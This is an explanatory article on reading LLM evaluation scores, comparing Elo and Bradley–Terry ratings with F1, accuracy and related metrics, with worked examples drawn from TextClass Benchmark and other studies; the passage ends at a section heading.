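# Relative rankings and absolute metrics in LLM evaluation: how to read Elo scores and F1 scores together

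## What Elo scores and F1 scores each measure

Researchers and companies evaluate large language models (LLMs) with absolute metrics and relative ratings. An absolute metric measures a model against a fixed standard, such as a set of questions with known answers. Accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score are absolute metrics. A relative rating measures a model only by comparison with other models. The most familiar is the Elo score, which comes from chess.

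Both kinds of score appear on leaderboards, the public tables that rank models, and they can seem to contradict each other. A model may top an Elo leaderboard such as Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, yet get a third of the questions wrong on a test with an answer key. Often both results are right, because a model can beat its rivals more often than it loses to them and still make many mistakes.

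### Four counts and the scores built on them

Suppose a website wants to find toxic posts. Moderators read 1,000 posts and label 100 of them toxic. Their labels are the ground truth, the reference answers for grading a model's output. A language model then reads the same posts and flags 120 of them, 80 toxic and 40 harmless.

| | Toxic (100) | Harmless (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (120) | 80 true positives (TP) | 40 false positives (FP) |
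| Not flagged (880) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix, and all the common metrics for such a task come from its four counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all posts that the model sorted correctly: (80 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.94.
- Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic: 80 / 120 = 0.667.
- Recall is the share of toxic posts that the model flagged: 80 / 100 = 0.80.
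- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 220 = 0.727.

The accuracy of 0.94 is much higher than the F1 of 0.727 because accuracy counts the 860 harmless posts that the model correctly left alone, and F1 ignores them. A program that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 on this test but an F1 of zero, because it would find no toxic posts. F1 is also a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A program that flags everything would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, which have an ordinary average of 0.55, but its F1 would be 0.18.

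F1 comes from document search. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces it to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 book *Information Retrieval*. People using a search engine care about the relevant documents, not the number of irrelevant ones it correctly left out, so the formula omits true negatives. Van Rijsbergen included a weight, β, for a user who cares β times as much about recall as about precision, and F1 is the version with β set to 1. Chinchor brought the measure to language processing in 1992, at a conference on extracting structured information from text. The conference took the letter F from a different function in Van Rijsbergen's book, seemingly by accident.

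F1 loses information, as does any single number computed from four counts. Christen and colleagues give an example with 1,000 objects, 300 of them positive. One classifier finds 195 of the positives and raises 12 false alarms, while another finds 280 and raises 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769, though a hospital or a moderation team would treat them as very different tools. Christen and colleagues conclude that nobody should report F1 without precision and recall.

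They also point out that F1, unlike precision and recall, does not estimate a probability. A related measure they call F*, TP / (TP + FP + FN), can be interpreted directly and always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1. In the example, F* is 80 / 140, or 0.571, which means that 57% of the 140 posts that were toxic or flagged were both.

When more than one class matters, evaluators have to average across classes. The harmless class has a precision of 860 / 880, a recall of 860 / 900 and an F1 of 0.966. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the class scores, here 0.847, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 applies the formula to the counts pooled from all classes. Every misplaced post is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so micro F1 equals accuracy, here 0.94. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows this for classification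 in general. Weighted F1 averages the class scores in proportion to class size, which gives 0.942.

Evaluators don't use these names consistently. Opitz finds that "macro F1" can also mean the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. That formula gives 0.849 here, only trivially different from the first formula's result, but the two can differ by as much as 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses "micro average F1" for the plain two-class score, which is 0.727 here. The same predictions on the same test can therefore have an "F1" anywhere from 0.727 to 0.942, depending on which average the evaluator used and what they called it.

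### The same model on a different test set

If the same model is tested on a set of posts that differs only in the share that are toxic, it still catches 80% of the toxic posts and still wrongly flags 40 in every 900 harmless ones, about 4.4%.

| Toxic share of test set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.80 | 0.258 | 0.954 |
| 10% | 0.667 | 0.80 | 0.727 | 0.940 |
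| 50% | 0.947 | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.878 |

F1 ranges from 0.26 to 0.87 with no change in the model, and accuracy moves in the opposite direction. Recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same because recall is calculated only from toxic posts and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) makes the general point that the share of positives in the data affects precision but neither of these rates. Precision changes because it depends on both classes. When harmless posts outnumber toxic ones 99 to 1, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are toxic posts.

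*Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models' behaviour, writes the dependence out. If r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and q is the number of negatives for each positive, then

F1 = 2r / (2r + q × f + (1 − r)).

With r = 0.80 and f = 0.044, the formula gives 0.727 when q = 9 and 0.867 when q = 1. The paper proposes a calibrated F1 that uses one value of q, chosen in advance, whatever the mix in the test data, so that scores from different data sets refer to the same hypothetical population.

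Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, is a remedy that needs no choice of q. It is the mean of the two classes' recalls, and for the example model it is 0.878 in every row of the table. Opitz describes it as the accuracy the model would have if all classes were equally common, which is why it matches the accuracy in the 50% row.

The share of positive examples in a test set matters less when every model takes the same test, but it can still change which model scores highest. Collot and colleagues compared two LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs. They used 1,000 labelled examples, 8.3% of which violated a safety policy. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other examples. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B scored higher on F1, macro F1 and accuracy, but A scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 0.81 to 0.75. If half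 the examples had been violations and each judge's error rates on violations and non-violations had stayed the same, A would also have had the higher F1, by about 0.80 to 0.69.

Collot and colleagues argue that judge A is the right choice for comparing how often different models misbehave. The measured difference between two models is the true difference times a constant, the judge's recall minus its false-alarm rate, which increases with balanced accuracy. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models 75.2% of the time, and choosing by F1 found it 61.7% of the time. The argument applies only to comparing models, and someone who has to read every flagged post by hand may sensibly prefer judge B.

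An absolute metric is absolute only in that it can be computed without comparing the model to another. Its value still depends on the test set. An F1 of 0.67 would be respectable on the test where 10% of the examples are toxic, but on the test where half are toxic, a program that flags everything also scores 0.67.

### How an Elo score works

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The international federation adopted it in 1970. The system predicts the result of a game from the two players' ratings, compares the prediction with the actual result, and adjusts both ratings in proportion to the error.

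Applied to language models, a "game" is a pairwise comparison: a person, an LLM judge or an automatic rule decides which of two models did better, or that they tied. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, set out the formulas as LLM evaluators use them. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A's expected score is its chance of winning plus half its chance of a tie, if the evaluator allows ties. The constant 400 sets the scale, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

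| Rating lead | Expected score of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Neighbouring models on a leaderboard are often separated by small Elo gaps. A model with a ten-point lead would win about 51 comparisons in 100 if there were no ties. Because a tie counts as half a win, the same rating gap can produce different records. An expected score of 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 47 wins, 34 ties and 19 losses.

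After the comparison, the evaluator updates each rating:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A),

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. K, the K-factor, is a constant that the evaluator picks, and it caps how far one result can move a rating. Chess uses 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices, by Boubdir and colleagues' account. Suppose A stands at 1600, B at 1500, and K is 32. If A wins, as expected, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64), about 11.5 points. If A loses, it drops about 20.5. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total number of points in the pool, the set of models that the evaluator rates together, never changes.

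### Fitting all the results at once

Elo designed his rating updates for people, whose skill changes over time and whose games arrive in order. A released language model has fixed weights, so the order in which an evaluator processes the votes carries no information about the model, but it still affects the ratings. Suppose two models start at 1500 and split two games, with K at 32. The model that won first finishes at about 1498.5 and the other at 1501.5, because the later result counts for more. Boubdir and colleagues measured how large such effects become over many matches.

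The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by considering all the results together. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician, worked it out in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each competitor i has a positive strength π_i, and the chance that i beats j is

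π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The Bradley-Terry model gives the same win probabilities as the Elo formula when π_i = 10^(R_i / 400), but the strengths are estimated differently. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) gives the likelihood, which is the product, over every pair, of the probabilities the model assigns to the results that occurred. The evaluator finds the strengths that maximize this likelihood. At the maximum, each competitor's total number of wins equals the total the formula predicts. The estimate does not use a K-factor or depend on the order of the matches.

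No formula gives the strengths directly when more than two competitors play arbitrary numbers of games, so a computer finds them by repeated correction. The classic procedure, also from Zermelo, always converges, though sometimes slowly. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) describes a newer variant, by Newman, that usually converges much faster.

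Match-by-match Elo roughly approximates the same fit. Each update nudges two ratings in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that the running scores never settle on the true strengths, whereas the fit to all results does, provided that true strengths exist. Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, switched to the full fit in December 2023. The announcement by LMSYS, which ran the leaderboard, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), lists more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals as the benefits. Many of the "Elo scores" now quoted for language models are therefore Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale. A 100-point gap means the same thing either way.

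The Elo model assumes that a single number can describe each competitor's strength, so the odds of winning multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons and B beats C in 64 of 100, the model rates A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It then predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This is useful when it works because evaluators don't have to run every pairing.

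Now suppose A and C do meet and split their 100 comparisons evenly, perhaps because C is good at exactly what A does badly. No three ratings can reproduce all of these results. The best fit places A about 33 points above B, and B about 33 points above C. It predicts that A will score 55% against B and 59% against C, but A actually scored 64% and 50%. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites a real case of poor fit, in matches among roughly 200 computer chess programs.

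The fit also fails when a model is undefeated. Raising its rating always makes the record more probable, so the best rating is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite strengths: however the competitors are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

### A scale without a zero

The expected-score formula depends on the ratings only through the difference R_B − R_A, so adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction. Similarly, in the Bradley–Terry form, doubling every strength leaves π_i / (π_i + π_j) unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues state this as the strengths being unique only up to a constant factor.

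The level of an Elo scale is therefore a convention. Boubdir and colleagues start their models at 1400, while González-Bustamante (2024), in *TextClass Benchmark*, starts them at 1500. The same results would give every model 100 more points on the second scale, so a reader who compared a 1450 from the first with a 1530 from the second could rank the two models in the wrong order.

Conventions can also change ratings when the models themselves haven't changed. For example, a leaderboard might always set the average rating at 1000 and have three models rated 1100, 1000 and 900. If a fourth model joins that is 400 points weaker than the weakest, keeping the average at 1000 raises each of the original models by 125 points, to 1225, 1125 and 1025, and puts the new model at 625. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the rating of one reference competitor, called an anchor, but the choice of anchor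 and its value is also a convention.

Gaps between Elo scores are more reliable than the scores themselves, though they also depend on which models are in the pool. In the example of A, B and C, the gap between A and B fell from 100 points to 33 when the games between A and C were added, even though the results between A and B stayed the same. Apart from sampling noise, adding models should change the gaps only when a single score per model fits the results badly.

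If every model in a pool improved but still beat each of the others as often as before, their Elo ratings would stay the same, even though their accuracy scores on a fixed test would all go up.

### "Which is better?" and "Is it good enough?"

Christen and colleagues write that people evaluate a classification method either to decide whether it is good enough for some purpose or to choose between competing methods. Elo scores help only with choosing. Someone whose taste resembles that of the people or programs that judged the comparisons can pick the higher-rated of two models and use the rating gap to estimate how often it will do better. Pairwise comparison also works where no answer key exists. Daynauth and colleagues observe that benchmarks relying on ground truth work poorly for open-ended writing and conversation, and that pairwise comparison spread among LLM evaluators partly for that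 reason.

An Elo score alone can't show whether a model is good enough. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and a model wins a question when it is right and the other is wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, they tie. A model's wins minus its losses, as a share of the questions, then equal the difference between the two accuracies, however much their mistakes overlap. Its expected score is one half plus half that difference. A model with 40% accuracy therefore scores 0.60 against one with 20%, which is a lead of about 70 Elo points. A model with 95% accuracy has the same score and lead against one with 75%, so the ratings alone can't distinguish a winner that is wrong on 60% of the questions from one that is wrong on 5%.

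González-Bustamante, whose benchmark publishes both scores, treats Elo as a measure of comparative strength and directs readers to F1 for absolute performance. F1 can support a judgement that a model is good enough, given a threshold and a test set that resembles the intended use. In the toxic-post example, a site with a million posts a day and the same 10% share of toxic ones could expect 80,000 correct flags, 40,000 false alarms and 20,000 misses. Its managers can decide whether they have the staff for that, though they would be relying more on precision and recall than on F1. If only 1% of the posts were toxic, the forecast would be 8,000 correct flags and 44,000 false alarms.

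Absolute metrics can also be used to choose between models, as long as the models were evaluated on the same test set. An evaluator who has the F1 scores of twenty models can rank them, or compare them in pairs and compute Elo scores from the results. But Elo scores, however exact, do not determine any model's F1 score.

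## TextClass Benchmark: Elo ratings computed from F1 scores

An evaluator can turn F1 scores into Elo scores by using them to decide matches between models. González-Bustamante does this in TextClass Benchmark, a set of leaderboards for researchers who use language models to label text. The tasks include flagging toxic posts, spotting misinformation and sorting bills by policy topic. The first leaderboards covered incivility in Chinese, English, German and Russian. By 2025 the benchmark had 17 leaderboards in 13 languages and had tested 112 models. Each leaderboard covers one task in one language, rates its models only against one another, and shows F1 and Elo side by side.

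The Elo and F1 scores come from the same predictions on the same texts, with no human voting. When they seem to disagree, the cause must be the conversion from F1 to Elo.

Every model joins a leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1500. In each cycle, or round of testing, every model plays every other model once. The model with the higher F1 score on a 750-item test set wins, but the match is a draw if the two scores are within 0.05 of each other. Ratings are then updated with the usual Elo formula, with K set to 40, so a win between equally rated models moves 20 points from the loser to the winner.

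### Two fields of three models

Suppose three models have F1 scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.94. The widest difference is 0.04, so all three matches are draws. The models have equal ratings, so each has an expected score of one half, which is also the score for a draw. Their ratings therefore stay at 1500 however many cycles they play.

Three much worse models, with F1 scores of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25, differ by at least 0.10, so every match has a winner. Say the best model plays the middle one first. It gains 20 points, for 1520 against 1480. It then beats the weakest model, still at 1500, and gains 18.9 because the formula already expected it to do slightly better than even. Finally the middle model beats the weakest and recovers the 20 points it lost. If the same matches recur in every cycle, the ratings keep spreading:

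| F1 | After cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 5 | Cycle 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1539 | 1571 | 1643 | 1719 |
| 0.35 | 1500 | 1500 | 1501 | 1501 |
| 0.25 | 1461 | 1429 | 1356 | 1280 |

After ten cycles, the model with an F1 of 0.45 has 1719 Elo points and the model with an F1 of 0.98 has 1500. These ratings are not comparable because they belong to different pools, but readers may be tempted to compare them on a page that lists the leaders of all the leaderboards together.

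The real leaderboards look much like this. These are some of the leaders on TextClass Benchmark in 2025:

| Leaderboard | Leader | Cycle | F1 | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English toxicity | Granite 3.2 (8B) | 11 | 0.982 | 1761 |
| Russian toxicity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 0.958 | 1812 |
| Hindi toxicity | Gemma 2 (9B) | 9 | 0.890 | 2140 |
| English policy topics | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 7 | 0.687 | 2100 |
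| English misinformation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6 | 0.456 | 2108 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores illustrate the arithmetic but don't show what current models can do. The leader in English misinformation has less than half the F1 of the leader in English toxicity, but its Elo is 347 points higher. Across all 17 leaderboards, the correlation between the leader's F1 and its Elo is about −0.46. The four leaders with the highest F1 are among the five with the lowest Elo.

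Easy tasks probably explain most of this. When many models can do a task almost perfectly, their F1 scores bunch near the top and most of their matches are draws. Hindi toxicity is an exception, because its leader has both a high F1 and the highest Elo of the 17 leaders. Presumably most of its rivals have F1 scores more than 0.05 lower.

### What the 0.05 margin does

A draw margin makes sense because a small difference in F1 on 750 items can be due to chance. The size of this effect can be estimated roughly by treating F1 as accuracy and assuming that two models make their mistakes independently. If both have a true score of 0.80, the difference between their measured scores has a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.05 would rarely happen by chance.

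The same margin is too wide near the top of the scale. If both models score about 0.96, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and a gap of 0.04 is very unlikely to be luck. A model with an F1 of 0.94 makes about three times as many errors for each toxic post it catches as a model with 0.98. That difference would matter to a researcher labelling a million posts, but every match between the two models counts as a draw.

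Draws are also not transitive. A model with an F1 of 0.90 draws with one at 0.86, which draws with one at 0.82, but the 0.90 model beats the 0.82 model. No set of three ratings can reproduce those results. If the models play each other over many cycles, their ratings settle at roughly 1631, 1500 and 1369. The Elo formula then gives the top model an expected score of 68% against the middle one, with which it always draws, and 82% against the bottom one, which it always beats.

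Such chains occur in real scores. *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (González-Bustamante, 2024) tested toxicity classifiers on 1,000 Spanish-language posts about protests in Argentina and Chile, each labelled by two human coders. It reported only absolute metrics. Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, had an F1 of 0.879 when it flagged every post it rated above 0.55. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral had 0.835 and Mistral NeMo 0.786. Under the match rule González-Bustamante later used for the leaderboards, Perspective would draw with Nous Hermes, and Nous Hermes with Mistral NeMo, but Perspective would beat Mistral NeMo.

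The Elo scores also depend on which metric decides the matches. With its usual threshold of 0.70, Perspective flagged no non-toxic posts but caught only 54% of the toxic ones, for an F1 of 0.704 and an accuracy of 0.756. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged almost everything, with a recall of 0.998, a precision of 0.616, an F1 of 0.762 and an accuracy of 0.667. GPT-3.5 Turbo wins this match on F1, but Perspective would win if accuracy decided it with the same margin. Draws can hide similar differences. GPT-4o and Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral drew because their F1 scores were only 0.009 apart, but GPT-4o caught 99% of the toxic posts with a precision of 0.735, while Nous Hermes caught 81% with a precision of 0.859.

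The size of a win makes no difference either. A model that leads by 0.06 earns as many points as one that leads by 0.40, if the ratings before the match are the same.

### Ratings that rise while F1 stays the same

In December 2024, GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) led the English policy leaderboard after five cycles, with an F1 of 0.687 and an Elo of 2007 (TextClass Benchmark, 2024). Two cycles later its F1 was unchanged, but its Elo had risen to 2100. Other leaders gained Elo points in the same way. The table combines these figures with those from an earlier December 2024 version of TextClass Benchmark and a version from about March 2025.

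| Leaderboard and model | F1 throughout | Elo, with cycle in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi toxicity, Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.890 | 1864 (2), 2056 (6), 2140 (9) |
| English policy, GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.687 | 2007 (5), 2100 (7) |
| Danish policy, GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.657 | 1709 (1), 1975 (4) |
| English toxicity, Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral | 0.977 | 1655 (2), 1671 (4), 1695 (8) |

The main cause is repetition. The test set and the models stay the same, so a match that one model won in cycle 5 has the same result in cycle 6. The repeat adds no evidence about which model is better, but the Elo update treats it as a new game and moves more points.

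The rating gap grows more slowly with each win, because each win makes the next one more predictable. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, notes that beating a much lower-rated opponent hardly changes the ratings. If two models start with equal ratings and one always wins, the gap is 40 points after one match and about 256 after ten. It passes 650 after a hundred matches and 1,060 after a thousand. After the early matches, each tenfold increase in the number of matches adds roughly 400 points, without limit.

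When the stronger model wins every match, the Elo gap has no correct final value, because even a Bradley–Terry fit gives that model no finite rating. The gap therefore depends mostly on K and on how many cycles the evaluator has run.

Draws slow the rise of higher-rated models' ratings. A model rated 1761 that draws with a model rated 1600 loses about 9 points, because its expected score was higher than the score for a draw. While their F1 scores stayed the same, Nous Hermes gained only 6 to 8 rating points per cycle in English toxicity, where it presumably drew with many close rivals, and GPT-4o gained almost 90 per cycle in Danish policy.

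New models are the other source of points. Matches only transfer points between models in a pool, but each new model adds 1500. If its rating then falls to 1300, the models already in the pool have gained 200 points in total.

Few of the points a newcomer loses go directly to the leader. At 2007, GPT-4o would gain only about 2 points for beating a newcomer at 1500, compared with about 14 for beating a rival 100 points below itself. The newcomer's points mostly go to models in the middle, and the leader gains them later by beating those models. But if a strong newcomer draws with a leader rated 2007, the leader loses about 18 points.

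Models with the same F1 can also have very different ratings if they joined at different times. Suppose a fourth model with the same F1 as the leader, 0.45, joins the weak field from the worked example after ten cycles. It draws with the leader and beats the other two. After one cycle it has about 1540 points, while the leader still has about 1720. The older model's expected score against the newer one is therefore 74%, although the two draw every time they meet.

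*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, fits a Bradley–Terry model to all its results at once. Doing the same in TextClass Benchmark would remove the effects of cycle count and of when each model joined, but any model that wins every match would still need an extra rule.

Models with the same Elo score on different benchmarks can have quite different F1 scores, even after only one cycle. The first-cycle leader in Danish policy had an F1 of 0.657 and the leader in English misinformation had 0.402, but both had an Elo of 1709.

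### Meta-Elo

F1 scores from different leaderboards are hard to average because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. The toxicity task has two categories, while the policy task has 21, the major topics in the Comparative Agendas Project scheme. González-Bustamante, in *Measuring Complexity and Reproducibility*, describes that number as quite challenging for most of the models. An F1 of 0.69 could be a poor result on the toxicity task and the best available result on the policy task. A relative rating partly avoids this problem, since beating the same models counts equally on an easy task and a hard one.

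Meta-Elo uses that property to give each model one rating across all its leaderboards. It multiplies the model's Elo on each leaderboard by a weight and combines the results. Four things determine the weight:

- the number of categories in the task, so that harder tasks count for more;
- the scarcity of data in the language, which favours languages other than English;
- the model's own F1 on that leaderboard;
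- the number of cycles the leaderboard has run.

González-Bustamante writes Meta-Elo as a sum of weighted ratings, but the scores in his chart lie between about 1350 and 1600. A plain sum over several leaderboards would normally fall well outside that range, so he must have scaled the weights to add up to one, which makes Meta-Elo a weighted average.

Because Meta-Elo is a weighted average, the F1 weight can only shift emphasis between a model's own leaderboards. It is not a bonus for high absolute performance. For example, suppose a model has an Elo of 1600 and an F1 of 0.95 on an easy task, and an Elo of 1400 and an F1 of 0.60 on a hard one. With F1 as the only weight, its Meta-Elo is (0.95 × 1600 + 0.60 × 1400) / 1.55, or about 1523, against a plain average of 1500. The easy task counts for more because the model's F1 is higher there, which works against the weight for difficult tasks.

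Meta-Elo can even fall when a model's F1 score improves. If the model raises its F1 on the hard task from 0.60 to 0.64 and no match result changes, its Elo on that task stays at 1400 but now has a larger weight, so its Meta-Elo falls to about 1519.

González-Bustamante fitted a quadratic curve to the relationship between Meta-Elo and a weighted F1, leaving out the two of 24 models whose weighted F1 was below 0.7. The curve had an R² of 0.981, meaning it accounted for about 98% of the variation in one of the two scores.

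The good fit is weak evidence that Elo summarizes performance well, because F1 scores determine the result of every match and then help set the weights. The method should produce a good fit even if the ratings add no new information.

His earlier study of Spanish posts can be used to check this without Meta-Elo weights. Its 17 classifier settings have F1 scores from 0.704 to 0.879. If each setting is compared with every other using the 0.05 margin, its balance is its wins minus its losses. The lenient version of Perspective has 11 wins and no losses, GPT-4o has a balance of +7, and the strict version of Perspective has 16 losses and no wins. If all 17 started at 1500 and the evaluator updated the ratings only once, at the end of the cycle, each rating would be 1500 plus 20 times this balance. A linear fit between the balances and the F1 scores has an R² of 0.98, or 0.97 without the strict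 version of Perspective, which is far below the rest.

One round of matches on one test set is therefore enough to get about the same fit as González-Bustamante reported. The benchmark seems to update ratings during a cycle, since one first-cycle rating is 1709, which isn't a multiple of 20 points away from 1500. This should change the early ratings only slightly. A more informative test would compare Elo scores with data not used to compute them, such as each model's F1 on new texts.

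## One set of predictions ranked two ways: classifiers and text generators

TextClass Benchmark decides each match by the two models' F1 scores on a whole test set. An evaluator can instead hold a separate match on every item, so that for each post or text the model with the output closer to the right answer wins. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, ranked the same outputs both ways, by item-level wins and by ordinary absolute metrics. They used three datasets:

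- Jigsaw has 63,812 online comments, which nine classifiers sorted into toxic and harmless.
- SST-5 has 2,210 review texts, which eight classifiers sorted into five grades of sentiment.
- CEval has 488 texts, which six systems rewrote to reverse their emotional tone.

The absolute metrics for the classifiers include accuracy and F1. Those for the text generators are edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the output into a reference text), word error rate, and chrF, an F-score based on the short character sequences that the output shares with the reference.

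The item-level ranking comes from a Bradley–Terry model in which a tie counts as half a win for each side. On Jigsaw, Levtsov and Ustalov drew a few hundred random comparisons per pair of classifiers instead of using every item. They chose that number because it gave stable rankings in trials. They measured agreement with Spearman's rho, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

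| Dataset | Bradley–Terry compared with | Original outputs | Outputs rounded to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | F1 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Jigsaw | Accuracy | −0.23 | 0.93 |
| SST-5 | F1 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| SST-5 | Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| CEval | chrF | 0.89 | – |

Each correlation comes from only six to nine models, so it changes a lot if a few models swap places. With nine models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7 about one time in 20. The correlations of 0.22 and −0.23 on Jigsaw are therefore indistinguishable from no relation, which is still surprising for two rankings of the same predictions.

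### Overconfident classifiers win item by item

Most classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and the evaluator counts anything above 0.5 as a "yes". Accuracy and F1 use only the yes or no, but the item-level matches use the number. If a comment is toxic, a classifier that outputs 1 beats one that outputs 0.97, although both classify the comment correctly.

XGBoost, a classifier built from decision trees, output only 0 or 1 on Jigsaw. When it was right, its error was zero, which was lower than the error of any classifier that output a value between 0 and 1. When it was wrong, its error was as large as possible, but each such mistake counted as only one lost match. The table converts the published Bradley–Terry strengths to the Elo scale and sets TTA + PL, the winning entry in the original Jigsaw competition, to zero.

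| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 | Elo, original outputs | Elo, rounded outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTA + PL | 0.895 | 0.740 | 0 | 0 |
| JMTC-20 | 0.895 | 0.739 | +2 | −1 |
| XLM-R | 0.889 | 0.714 | +22 | −10 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.886 | 0.721 | −35 | −6 |
| XLM-R Conv1D | 0.883 | 0.731 | +124 | −7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Bayesian | 0.849 | 0.171 | −181 | −18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.835 | 0.523 | +98 | −26 |
| NB-SVM | 0.821 | 0.367 | −25 | −31 |
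| XGBoost | 0.754 | 0.572 | +203 | −55 |

XGBoost has the lowest accuracy but the highest rating. Its 203-point lead over TTA + PL implies an expected score of 76%, very close to its accuracy of 75.4%. We would see this if it won nearly every comment it labelled correctly and lost the rest.

The Jigsaw labels are a weakness because Levtsov and Ustalov had no official answers for the test comments and rebuilt them by majority vote among the nine classifiers. Accuracy and F1 here measure agreement with that consensus, and four of the nine classifiers are variants of one language model, XLM-R. But this can't explain XGBoost's rise, because both rankings use the same labels and XGBoost matched them least often.

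Forecasting contests have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) cites a model in which forecasters who want to finish first typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe, and such misreporting also occurs in real competitions. Statisticians avoid it with proper scoring rules, which, unlike counts of item-level wins, give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting an honest probability.

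Mean absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule either, though it is an average. Suppose a classifier is 80% sure that a comment is toxic, and comments like this one are toxic 80% of the time. If it outputs 0.8, its expected error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. It can lower its expected error to 0.20 by outputting 1 instead.

Levtsov and Ustalov tested the effect by adding a rounded copy of each Jigsaw classifier to the pool. The copy gives the same yes-or-no answers as the original, so its F1 is the same, but its outputs no longer show its confidence. JMTC-20 and its copy both have an F1 of 0.739, but the copy's rating is about 331 points higher. The copy also has a lower mean absolute error (0.105 versus 0.151). Rounding did worsen the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random toxic comment gets a higher number than a random harmless one. JMTC-20's AUC fell from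 0.955 to 0.811.

### With yes-or-no answers, item-level wins reproduce accuracy

After rounding, two Jigsaw classifiers tie on a comment when both are right or both are wrong, which happened in 88% of comparisons. As on any test scored right or wrong, the gap in accuracy between the two equals wins minus losses, divided by the number of comments.

An appendix to *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series such as retail sales, proves that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models in the order of their average win rates if every model faces every other on the same tasks and ties count as half-wins. This is because the fit makes each model's predicted total wins equal its actual total, and a higher rating always means more predicted wins against the same opponents. When answers are either right or wrong, a model's average win rate increases with its accuracy, so the Elo order must match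 the accuracy order.

The correlation with accuracy on the rounded Jigsaw outputs was 0.93 rather than 1, probably because of the sampling. Three of the classifiers have accuracies between 0.883 and 0.889, which are too close to separate reliably with a few hundred comparisons per pair, most of them ties.

On SST-5, rounding made the two rankings agree less, mostly because of one classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). It is fifth of eight in the Bradley–Terry ranking of the original outputs but first in the ranking of the rounded ones, where it leads by about 158 Elo points. Its F1 is the fourth highest. Levtsov and Ustalov blame its extreme confidence scores. Judging from their tables, these scores seem to have helped because they survive rounding. With five classes, a classifier's top score is often below one half, so rounding turns it into zero and leaves no answer. Rounding cut the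 accuracy of Flair-BERT, the most accurate classifier, from 0.511 to 0.353, but the SVM's only from 0.414 to 0.384. Taking each classifier's top class as its answer would have left the accuracies unchanged.

Levtsov and Ustalov also had three simulated models guess yes or no at random 1,000 times each. Accuracy, F1 and AUC were all 0.5, but the Bradley–Terry fit rated one model highest, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.5 with the other rankings. They conclude that pairwise comparison is poorly suited to near-identical models. The simulation is weak evidence for that, because rankings of three models without ties can only have a correlation of 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Any method that reports enough decimals will also put three guessers in some order. The sensible remedy is to publish confidence intervals, which would show that the three ratings overlap.

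### Item-level wins and F1

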